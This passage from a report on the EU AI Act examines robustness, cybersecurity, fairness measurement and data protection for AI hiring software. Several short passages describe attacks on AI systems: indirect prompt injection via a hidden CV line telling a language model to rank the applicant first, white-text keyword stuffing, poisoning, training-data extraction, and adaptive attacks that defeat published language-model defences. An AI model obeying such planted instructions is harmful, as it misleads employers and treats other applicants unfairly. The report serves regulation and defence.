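- Confidentiality attacks: someone questions the tool until it reveals details of the CVs it learned from.
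- Model flaws: the design has weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

The article also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. If the CV software marks down people with career gaps, employers will hire fewer of them. If the software then retrains on new hires, its data will contain even less evidence that such people do well. The provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

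Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, contrast the Act's requirement of an "appropriate" level of robustness in one paragraph with its requirement that systems be "as resilient as possible" in another. The first phrase lets a provider weigh robustness against other aims, while the second, read literally, would require every possible gain in resilience, even if it made the system less accurate. A tool that gave every applicant 50 points would be fully resilient but useless, so an authority would probably have to read the two phrases together.

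### Accidents and attacks

Under the Act, the cause of a failure determines which duty applies. Nolte and colleagues interpret the robustness duty as covering accidental causes and the cybersecurity duty as covering deliberate ones. Engineers use "robustness" for both. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) divides it into adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and non-adversarial robustness, which concerns things like noise, worn sensors and changes in the data. Not all legal writers follow the Act's division. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets "robustness" in Article 15 as a system's ability to withstand people who try to get round its safeguards.

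A CV may contain invisible keywords because the applicant added them in white text to raise her score, or because a free template left them there without her knowledge. The software makes the same mistake in both cases, but the first is a cybersecurity problem and the second is a robustness problem. The vendor can use one test for both, but it should be careful when filing research results as evidence, because a paper on "robustness" may be relevant only to the cybersecurity duty.

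The Act also regulates whole systems, as Nolte and colleagues point out, while researchers often test models on their own. A system whose model misjudges Polish CVs could still be robust if its software recognises those CVs and passes them to a recruiter unscored. A system with a good model can still be fragile, for example if the component that reads PDFs loses the second column of a page.

### Three families of test

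The main international guidance is SC 42's ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers only neural networks. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first part of the series divides methods for assessing robustness into three families.

Statistical methods measure how much performance drops. If the CV software finds 88% of suitable applicants when their CVs are clean and 83% when the CVs contain typing errors, the drop is 5 percentage points. Formal methods prove mathematically that a system behaves as required for every input in a defined region, but the proofs depend on restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. For example, experienced recruiters might review the software's scores for unusual CVs.

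Part 2 of the series, from 2023, covers formal methods. ISO (2025) circulated a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, for comment. The draft requires developers to describe the intended domain (the inputs the system is meant to handle) and the changes the system should withstand. They must test each change separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, because a system might cope with bad lighting or a tilted camera alone but fail when both occur together. After release, they must regularly collect data from actual use and repeat the assessment.

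The draft separates unusual inputs inside the domain from inputs outside it. For software that recognises the German spoken in Germany, a poor microphone is an in-domain problem, while Austrian German is out of domain. Testing the software on Austrian speakers doesn't make it suitable for them, but it lets buyers in Austria know what to expect.

Robustness can also mean either stability, where the output stays the same, or sensitivity, where it may change within a limit. Stability suits software that sorts things into categories. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), illustrates sensitivity with an AI-controlled insulin pump, whose dose has to vary but must stay within the manufacturer's recommended range. The career-gap test applies sensitivity to the CV software's scores by allowing an average drop of less than 3 points.

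### A guarantee around a single input

Stability has an exact mathematical form. A system *f* is locally robust at an input *x* if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change considered. The definition does not require the original answer to be correct, so a system that misses a tumour in a scan and in every slightly altered copy is still locally robust at that scan.

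The guarantee also covers only one input. In AESIA's example, a classifier that recognises a car in a photograph should still recognise it after a 5-degree rotation. Passing this test does not guarantee that the classifier will pass with another photograph, so AESIA advises making local tests as extensive as possible.

The word "every" is the difficult part, because nobody can try every altered copy of a scan one by one. Randomised smoothing, a method for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019, avoids the need to. The software makes many copies of the scan, adds random noise to each and returns the most common answer. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the noise, pA a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, and pB an upper limit on the probability of any other answer. The result then cannot change for any alteration smaller than

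R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, the two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, and

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The guarantee covers only very small changes when they are spread across a whole image. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, is an alteration of about 1.5. No doctor would notice that change, but it is above the guarantee's limit of 0.64. The guarantee does cover any change smaller than 0.64 to a single value, however an attacker chooses it.

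The guarantee applies to the smoothed version of the software, not to the original model. The software must estimate the two probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence. More noise can increase R, but it hides detail, which may make the software less accurate.

### What 3,000 successful tests prove

A simpler method is to count failures. Suppose the vendor of the CV software draws 3,000 CVs at random from the kind it expects to receive and changes the layout of each. It counts a failure whenever a score moves by more than 3 points, and finds none. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The vendor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

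A single failure would raise the limit to about 0.16%. The vendor would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to support a limit of 0.01%. Even at a failure rate just under 0.1%, a tool that scores a million applications a year would fail nearly a thousand times.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so 100 versions each of 30 CVs provide much weaker evidence than 3,000 different CVs. The result applies only to this change of layout and to CVs like those in the sample. If the sample came from office workers, the vendor has learned little about how the tool treats electricians.

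The changes made to an input in a robustness test also have to leave the correct answer unchanged. AESIA's guide describes a test for software that detects false complaints. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false complaints, replaces 5% of the words in each at random with words from a general Spanish vocabulary, and checks how much the results vary. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it replaces ten words in a 200-word complaint. If one of them is "not", the correct answer may change, and a tester who counts every changed answer as a failure could penalise the software for a correct answer.

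### What the tests miss

Passing one kind of robustness test is weak evidence that a system will withstand a different kind of change. Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical image classifiers built on the same type of neural network. Researchers tested the first, which detects kidney cancer, with six kinds of deliberate attack at three strengths each. Developers trained the second, which detects signs of tuberculosis, on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both tests addressed plausible dangers, but a classifier that resists every attack could still fail on patients from another country.

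Performance can also fall when the mix of inputs changes, even if no individual input is unusual. Suppose the CV software judges 95% of office workers correctly but only 80% of tradespeople. A vendor that tests it on equal numbers of each will report 87.5% accuracy. An employer that receives four applications from tradespeople for every one from an office worker will get 83% from the same software. ISO's draft treats a shift in the mix of users as a robustness concern. For this reason, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check on whether the provider can detect changes in incoming data.

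Language causes a deeper problem, because the size of a change to a text is a poor guide to how much its meaning changes. Adding "never" to "I have managed a team" reverses the claim. Translating a CV from French into English changes almost every word but should not affect the score. The ε in the definition of local robustness therefore has no obvious equivalent for text. If the system writes text instead of giving a score, "the same output" is also hard to define, since two differently worded summaries of a CV can be equally good.

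Agents, which carry out a series of actions, are even harder to test. An agent that reads applications, emails referees and updates a database may misread one reply and then base ten otherwise sensible steps on that mistake. The tester therefore has to examine whole sequences of actions, and there are too many possible sequences to sample well. ISO's draft recommends statistical tests of sequences only where the range of possible outputs is small enough, which excludes most agents that work in ordinary language.

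Random tests can also understate the risk from attackers. A failure rate of 0.1% is reassuring if failures occur by chance, but not if one applicant finds a phrase that fools the tool and posts it online. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences for language models, adapting their methods to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported rates near zero. A vendor that tests only against last year's attacks may therefore greatly overestimate how secure its system is.

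Test results can go out of date even if the vendor changes nothing. If the CV software relies on another company's language model, an update to that model may suddenly change the software's scores. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of the ratings, and their comments about this problem led the researchers to add a 44th requirement, on outside components and suppliers. The ratings show that the list seems sensible to people in the field, but nobody has yet tested whether following it helps auditors find more faults.

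### The cybersecurity standards

The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five threats in Article 15. Its chapter on testing covers tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, confidentiality tests and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. A separate clause covers assumptions about what an attacker knows. These assumptions can change a result completely, because an attacker who has a copy of the model can practise attacks on it in private. iTeh gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date.

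The draft also covers attacks specific to generative AI. It defines "indirect prompt injection" as hiding instructions in data that a system will later process, such as a line in a CV telling a language model to rank the applicant first. Its introduction states that the standard does not guarantee protection against all attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure instead, provided it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is reasonable while defences are so unreliable, but it means that two vendors could both conform and have very different protection.

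The standard leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting servers and passwords. Much of this falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, such as routers and password managers. According to *Recital 77* of the AI Act, if a high-risk system is subject to both laws, its provider can show that it meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. This does not count towards accuracy or robustness, so a vendor that has shown that outsiders can't easily manipulate its tool would still have to show that the tool can read a two-column CV.

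The set of standards for the Cyber Resilience Act is also incomplete. The first, which contains general principles, came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### Should there be a pass mark?

Neither the AI Act nor ISO's draft sets a general pass mark for robustness. The draft instead requires the developer to set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the specific use and good practice. A developer that doesn't set one at the outset must do so during design, after measuring the system's baseline performance. Allowing this delay is realistic, because developers often can't know in advance what is achievable, but it also lets them choose a threshold they already expect the system to meet.

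As with accuracy, no single pass mark for robustness would suit every use of AI. A general pass mark would also require a general list of changes to test, but even similar systems, such as the two medical classifiers, need different tests. Setting the mark too high could do harm, because making a system more robust sometimes makes it less accurate or fair.

Giving vendors complete freedom also has drawbacks. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers vendors questions based on Article 15, such as which measures check accuracy, what limits those checks have, and whether employers can understand the figures. The answers would help an inspector follow the vendor's reasoning, but a vendor could answer every question and still not know whether its tool was robust enough. Large companies that misjudge this risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual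 turnover, whichever is higher, so clearer thresholds would help them as well as the people their systems affect.

Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared principles and terms, with more detailed standards for particular fields. The detailed standards would list the changes that matter in each field and guide the choice of tests. A public repository of methods, which providers could add to, would keep the advice current. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC already allows specifications for particular uses. The main difficulty is capacity, because JTC 21 has not finished the general standards.

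The robustness standard has had a slow start. AESIA's December 2025 guide describes prEN 18229-2 as the future basic standard for both accuracy and robustness, but by July 2026 Portail Qualité listed that number as a standard on transparency. Accuracy has moved to Part 4 (StandICT.eu, *AI trustworthiness framework*) and robustness to Part 5, a project that began on 4 August 2026 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*). The drafters can presumably reuse earlier work, but they have only sixteen months before the first high-risk duties apply. SC 42's more general series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, and JTC 21's prEN 18281, on evaluating computer vision, were also still in preparation in July. Neither ISO/IEC 24029 nor prEN 18281 deals specifically with software that reads CVs. ISO's draft refers developers of language systems to ISO/IEC 23282 for suitable performance measures, which SC 42 was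 also still writing.

A workable compromise would be to set pass marks only for narrow tests where almost everyone agrees on the right result. In hiring software, changing the file format should not move an applicant's score, and a hidden instruction should not raise it. A committee could set strict limits for both without deciding what makes a good applicant. Vendors might train their tools just to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen's engineers designed cars to pass emissions tests, so testers would have to keep some examples secret and replace them often. But people disagree about whether an employer may consider a career gap at all. A robustness test can measure how many points an applicant loses for a gap, but the acceptable number depends on what counts as fair.

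## How is fairness measured, and what does the law demand?

Two sets of EU rules affect how a hiring tool may treat a career gap. The AI Act requires the vendor to look for bias in its data and address any it finds. Equality law, which is decades older, determines whether a difference between women and men is unlawful. Neither contains a formula for fairness. Statisticians have several, and a tool can meet one but fail the others.

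### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that a high-risk system learns from (training data), that developers use to adjust it (validation data) and that are used to check it independently before sale (testing data). In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, the article lists eight subjects for the vendor's data practices, including where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, whether there are enough, and which gaps could prevent compliance.

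The vendor must check the data for bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take appropriate measures against any it finds. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the tool will assess, and reflect the place and setting where employers will use it. A vendor may combine datasets to achieve this, for example by adding Polish CVs to Irish ones. If a system doesn't learn from data, only its testing data must meet these rules.

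A hiring tool can learn an employer's past preference for men even from complete and error-free data. The data's labels also need scrutiny, because a vendor may label past recruits "good" or "bad" using their managers' opinions, which are only a proxy for how well the recruits worked.

The AI Act defines neither bias nor a risk of discrimination, as Mittelstadt (2024) points out in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for national equality bodies. Article 10 also regulates the data, not the tool's decisions. Article 9 partly fills this gap by requiring that the tool be tested against measures and thresholds set beforehand. A vendor breaks this rule if it runs ten fairness tests and then picks the most flattering one, but it may comply if it picks a lenient measure in advance and can argue that the measure suits the tool's purpose.

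Some of these tests need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, which a new Article 4a lets vendors use under strict conditions.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under the EU's equality directives, an employer discriminates directly when it treats someone less favourably than a comparable person because of a protected characteristic. The protected characteristics in employment are sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The employer's intentions don't matter, and the law allows only narrow exceptions, though it is more flexible about age. An employer whose CV software deducts points because an applicant is a woman discriminates directly, even if nobody at the employer or the vendor knows about it.

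Indirect discrimination starts with a rule that looks neutral, such as a deduction for career gaps. The rule is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. A rejected applicant first has to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer then has to prove that there was none. Statistics can supply those facts, though Mittelstadt warns that courts don't always admit them.

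Courts have never fixed how large the disadvantage must be. Mittelstadt collects phrases the EU's Court of Justice has used, including "considerably more", "far more" and "almost exclusively women", and concludes that translating them into numbers is difficult if not impossible. The Court came close to setting a number in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a case about a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought these figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time.

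A large gap doesn't settle a case either. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store had excluded many part-time employees, most of them women, from its pension scheme. The Court held that the store could do this only if the exclusion met a real business need and was necessary to meet it. Two employers could therefore use the same CV software, with the same effect on women, and only one might break the law. A hospital might be able to show that a surgeon who has not operated for two years needs retraining. A company that applies the same deduction to receptionists would find it much harder to justify.

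Since 1978, American agencies have used a simpler test that has no equivalent in EU law. They generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

It can also be hard to tell whether a trained model discriminates directly or indirectly. Suppose hiring software isn't given an applicant's sex but has learned to mark down CVs that mention a women's football team. Many lawyers would treat this as indirect discrimination because the criterion looks neutral. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), argue that many such cases are direct discrimination. The distinction matters because an employer usually can't justify direct discrimination by showing that the tool is useful.

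### Three measures and one applicant tool

Computer scientists have proposed many measures of fairness, and three come up repeatedly. In the formulas below, P means "the share of", a vertical bar means "among", and A and B are two groups of applicants.

- **Demographic parity:** the tool accepts the same share of each group.
  P(accepted | A) = P(accepted | B)
- **Equalised odds:** qualified applicants have the same chance of acceptance in each group, and so do unqualified applicants.
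  P(accepted | qualified, A) = P(accepted | qualified, B)
  P(accepted | unqualified, A) = P(accepted | unqualified, B)
- **Predictive parity:** the accepted applicants are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they come from.
  P(qualified | accepted, A) = P(qualified | accepted, B)

Suppose the CV software assesses 100 applicants from each group. Fifty applicants in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. In both groups, the software accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

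| | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 40 of 50 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | Yes |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 10 of 50 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | Yes |
| All applicants accepted | 50 of 100 (50%) | 38 of 100 (38%) | No, the ratio is 0.76 |
| Accepted applicants who are qualified | 40 of 50 (80%) | 24 of 38 (63%) | No |

The software satisfies equalised odds but fails the other two measures. A qualified applicant has the same chance of an interview in either group. But group B's overall interview rate is only 0.76 times the other group's, which would fail the American four-fifths test. The employer may also notice that more than a third of the people it interviews from group B are unqualified, and start to distrust everyone from that group.

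A gap of 12 points or more among only 200 applicants calls for caution, because it would appear by chance about 9% of the time even if the software's true acceptance rates were equal. With 2,000 applicants, a gap that size would almost never appear by chance.

The vendor could achieve demographic parity by lowering the cut-off score for group B until the software accepted 50 people, perhaps 27 qualified and 23 unqualified. But qualified applicants would then have a 90% chance of an interview in group B and only 80% in group A, and the share of group B's interviewees who were qualified would fall from 63% to 54%.

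Raising the cut-off for group B has the opposite effect. If the software accepted 20 qualified and 5 unqualified people from group B, it would satisfy predictive parity, since 80% of those accepted from each group would be qualified. But it would now reject a third of group B's qualified applicants and accept half as many people from group B as from group A.

Separate cut-offs also raise a legal problem. If the groups are women and men, the vendor would be treating applicants differently because of their sex in order to make the results more equal. EU law allows this kind of positive action only within narrow limits.

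### Why the measures conflict

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high rating was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica relied on part of equalised odds, and the company on predictive parity.

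Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why a tool like this generally can't satisfy both. Let *p* be the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, *v* the share of those accepted who are qualified, *q* the share of qualified applicants accepted, and *u* the share of unqualified applicants accepted. For any group,

u = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × q

In group A, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Suppose the vendor wants the same *v* and *q* in group B, where *p* is 0.3. The first term falls to 0.43, so *u* must fall to about 0.09. The software would then accept about 9% of unqualified applicants in group B and 20% in group A, which violates equalised odds.

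The result holds when the groups contain different shares of qualified people and the tool accepts some unqualified people as well as some qualified ones. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a given score indicates the same chance of being qualified in both groups, the groups can't also have equal average scores among both their qualified and their unqualified members. The exceptions are perfect prediction and groups with equal shares of qualified people.

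Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. If the share of qualified people differs between groups, a tool can satisfy both only by accepting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless.

A vendor can reduce some of these conflicts by making its tool more accurate, but demographic parity may get worse. A perfect tool would accept exactly the 50 qualified applicants in group A and the 30 in group B, and the ratio would fall from 0.76 to 0.60.

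All of this assumes that somebody knows who is qualified. Suppose biased recruiters had wrongly marked 20 of group B's applicants as unqualified. Each group would then have 50 qualified applicants. If the software accepted 4 of those 20, it would have accepted 28 of group B's 50 qualified applicants, or 56%, compared with 80% in group A. The software would fail the one measure it seemed to pass, and the vendor's test would not reveal this because it uses the recruiters' labels. Checking the labels can therefore matter more than choosing the measure.

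### What the standards add

SC 42's main reference on the subject is the technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021). It defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some people, groups or objects compared with others. That definition is neutral, since a tool for screening applicants has to treat qualified and unqualified ones differently to be useful. Fairness concerns the effects on people. Under the report's description, an outcome is fair if it fits accepted facts and social norms and does not result from favouring some people or discriminating unjustly against others. This leaves open the hard question of which discrimination is unjust.

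The report is more useful for finding where bias comes from. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) counts 23 types of bias in the report. Some are habits of thought, such as a recruiter's tendency to trust a computer too readily. Others come from data, for example when the people in a dataset don't match those the tool will assess, or from engineering decisions, such as which details of a CV the model uses. The report also describes several measures of fairness, including demographic parity and equalised odds, but it sets no requirements.

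TS 12791, a technical specification that SC 42 published in 2024 and CEN and CENELEC have adopted, sets requirements for treating unwanted bias. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), covers systems that sort things into categories or predict numbers, including those that score CVs. It applies from a system's first plans to its disposal. The organisation must consider groups at risk even if the data don't show who belongs to them, because a model may still identify them from other information. It must also consider the unintended effects that could come from using labels such as managers' ratings in place of something that can't be observed.

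The draft requires the organisation to set "appropriate tolerances for functional correctness" before it evaluates the system, and to justify them in writing. Criteria for the system's outputs must be numerical, such as a maximum rate of false positives or false negatives. If the system is less accurate for some groups than others, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why. It must also declare which stakeholders took part in the decisions, and those stakeholders must say whether they are satisfied with how the system works.

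The organisation therefore chooses both the measure and the threshold, but it must disclose at least some information about the choice and the resulting gaps. The emphasis on correctness favours measures such as equalised odds, which compare error rates, over demographic parity. This is reasonable if the labels are sound, but if they aren't, the tool in the example would look equally correct for both groups while rejecting many good applicants from group B.

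The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. TS 12791 refers to Part 2 for measures of data quality that may vary between groups, and to Part 4 for the process of managing quality. AESIA's *Data and data governance guideline* lists Parts 1 to 5 as references. The series defines data quality as meeting the organisation's own data requirements for a particular context. A vendor that decides it needs 200 CVs from applicants over 50 therefore meets its requirement with 200, even if that is too few to detect age bias.

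The European drafts have to go further, because the Commission's request requires CEN and CENELEC to address fundamental rights. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft on datasets, prEN 18284, defines ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. The June 2025 outline in Davenport (2025), *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, also covers the independence of testing data. If an applicant's old CV is in the training data and her new one is in the testing data, the software may do well on the test simply because it was trained on much of the same information.

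The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias in data and bias from the design of algorithms. The scope of DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording is risky if a vendor reads it alone, because an employer that wants recruits who resemble its mostly male staff might call the resulting preference intended. The scope also refers to the AI Act, whose rule on bias covers any bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, so a careful reader would reject that excuse, but the final standard should do so explicitly.

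Neither draft is finished, so it remains open whether prEN 18283 will prescribe a measure or a threshold. The 2025 outline has a chapter on measures of bias, which Davenport, the working group's convenor, marked "help welcomed". Mittelstadt expects the standards to offer methods for measuring bias but not to decide which biases are lawful. The working group met in January 2026 to work on both drafts and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June, before public enquiry. DIN gives November 2026 as the date for an English draft of the bias standard. Even if the enquiry stays on schedule, vendors will probably have to choose their measures long before the final text appears.

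### What experiments find

A vendor of hiring tools can't rely on general claims about which groups AI favours. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) asked five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned applicants' sex and race at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain differences in average scores. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cut-off, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

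*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found a different pattern. The study used three language models to match more than 500 CVs with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations, and varied the names on the CVs. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the tests, and women's names in only 11.1%. CVs with names associated with Black men again did badly.

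The two studies used different models and tasks, which may explain why their findings about women differ. AI companies have since replaced most of these models, and neither study followed real hiring decisions. Even so, the difference in findings means that an employer can't assume one tool's bias will resemble another's.

Both experiments also show the danger of comparing groups by only one characteristic at a time. A vendor that compared all women with all men might miss the penalty for Black men. EU law has a similar weakness. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice held that if treatment does not discriminate on either of two grounds alone, combining the grounds does not create a new kind of discrimination.

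A gap of 3 points is small by the American test. If the software accepted 50% of one group and 47% of another, the ratio would be 0.94. But if the applicant's name alone caused the gap, a European court could find direct discrimination, however small the gap is. A test that changes only the name can't detect indirect discrimination, because the rest of the CV stays the same. For example, a tool could ignore names and still penalise career breaks.

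### Should anyone fix the measure?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that developers can't build the EU's legal test for discrimination into software. Courts decide case by case whom to compare, what counts as a disadvantage, how large it must be and whether the employer has a good enough reason for it. A fixed measure would replace these judgements with a choice by engineers.

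They propose a common statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence for courts to interpret. It compares a group's share of the people accepted with its share of the people rejected, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant way. In the worked example, group B makes up 43% of those accepted (38 of 88) but 55% of those rejected (62 of 112), which suggests a disadvantage. Among qualified applicants, group B makes up 37.5% of both the accepted and the rejected, so the disadvantage disappears. A court would then have to decide whether the employer's definition of "qualified" was legitimate, which the statistic can't determine.

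The opposing view is that a duty without set measures can't be enforced. The worked example supports this too. The vendor could choose equalised odds in advance, pass its own test and file the result. An inspector who objected to the ratio of 0.76 could not cite any rule requiring the vendor to consider it. Buyers also can't compare two tools if one vendor reports error rates and the other reports acceptance rates. The lack of set measures matters more because, for most hiring tools, the vendor assesses its own compliance.

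In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) warn that European standards may be too vague to guide anyone, or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values. They also doubt that a standards committee has the legitimacy to settle such questions alone, or that people with opposing interests can agree on an answer.

However, a standard can prescribe what vendors must measure without setting a pass mark, as New York City's rules on bias audits for hiring tools already do. The final version of prEN 18283 could require every vendor of a hiring tool to report acceptance rates, both kinds of error rate and the share of accepted applicants who were qualified, for each group and for the main combinations of groups. The vendor would also have to state how many people it tested, say who decided which of them were qualified, and explain any substantial gap between groups. Courts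 would still decide whether the explanation was good enough.

This would fit Mittelstadt's advice that equality bodies insist on consistent, wide-ranging evidence rather than look for one test that suits every system. Vendors would also find it much harder to choose a flattering measure. The main drawback is that they would need to know more about the people in their data. For small groups, such as disabled applicants from an ethnic minority, even a large vendor may have too few CVs to distinguish bias from chance.

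## How is personal data protected when AI is built and used?

A vendor that wants to check whether its CV software treats ethnic groups differently needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, which EU privacy law normally forbids it to collect. Most of that law is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. The European Union confirmed when it amended the AI Act in July 2026 that the Act leaves the GDPR in force, except for what two of the Act's articles say about testing for bias and supervised trials of new systems. Any AI tool that uses personal data must therefore satisfy the GDPR, and a high-risk tool must also satisfy the AI Act.

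The two laws divide responsibility differently. Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use the data. A vendor that trains its software on CVs is normally the controller for the training. An employer that uses the software to choose recruits is a controller for that use, and the vendor may be only a processor, which handles data on the employer's instructions.

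### Collecting CVs and training a model

Any use of personal data needs one of six legal bases. Consent is a poor basis in recruitment, because people must give it freely, and applicants may fear they won't be hired if they refuse. Many AI developers rely instead on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require permission.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained how to assess this basis in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must pass three tests:

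1. Its interest is lawful, clearly stated and real. Building software to rank applicants would probably qualify, but collecting CVs in case they prove useful would not.
2. It needs the data for that purpose, and no less intrusive method would work. A vendor that could train on 50,000 CVs without names would struggle to justify using 500,000 with them.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override its own.

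The third test depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who sent her CV to one employer in 2019 would hardly expect a software vendor to train an AI model on it. Extra safeguards can help the vendor pass the test, but those that the GDPR already requires do not count.

Purpose limitation also restricts sharing the CVs. The employer collected them to fill vacancies, and training a commercial product is a different purpose. Without consent or a specific law, the employer can hand them over only if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the applicants.

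Under the principle of data minimisation, the vendor may use only the data it needs. It can usually remove names, photographs and home addresses before training. The controller must also build such protections into the system from the start and make the most protective settings the default. An employer therefore has to buy software that lets it comply, which gives vendors a commercial reason to design for privacy.

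The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The assessment describes the processing, why it is necessary, the risks, and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the data protection authority before the processing starts. An employer that ranks applicants automatically will normally need such an assessment. Since July 2026, a public employer can reuse parts of it in the fundamental rights assessment that the AI Act requires.

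### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even when a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

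In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the Court of Justice rejected a version of companies' argument that Article 22 did not apply if a person took the final step. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her only in general terms how it calculated scores, and said the decision was the bank's. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

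The same reasoning probably applies to the CV software. If a recruiter reads only the applications at the top of the list, the ranking has in effect rejected the rest. A recruiter who reads every application and often departs from the ranking is in a much safer position. The software's logs could help settle the question by showing how often recruiters open low-ranked applications.

### When is a trained model itself personal data?

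Training on CVs adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, rather than storing the CVs as files. Some developers have argued that these numbers are not personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that this is not always true, because attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model, and ordinary users occasionally do so by accident.

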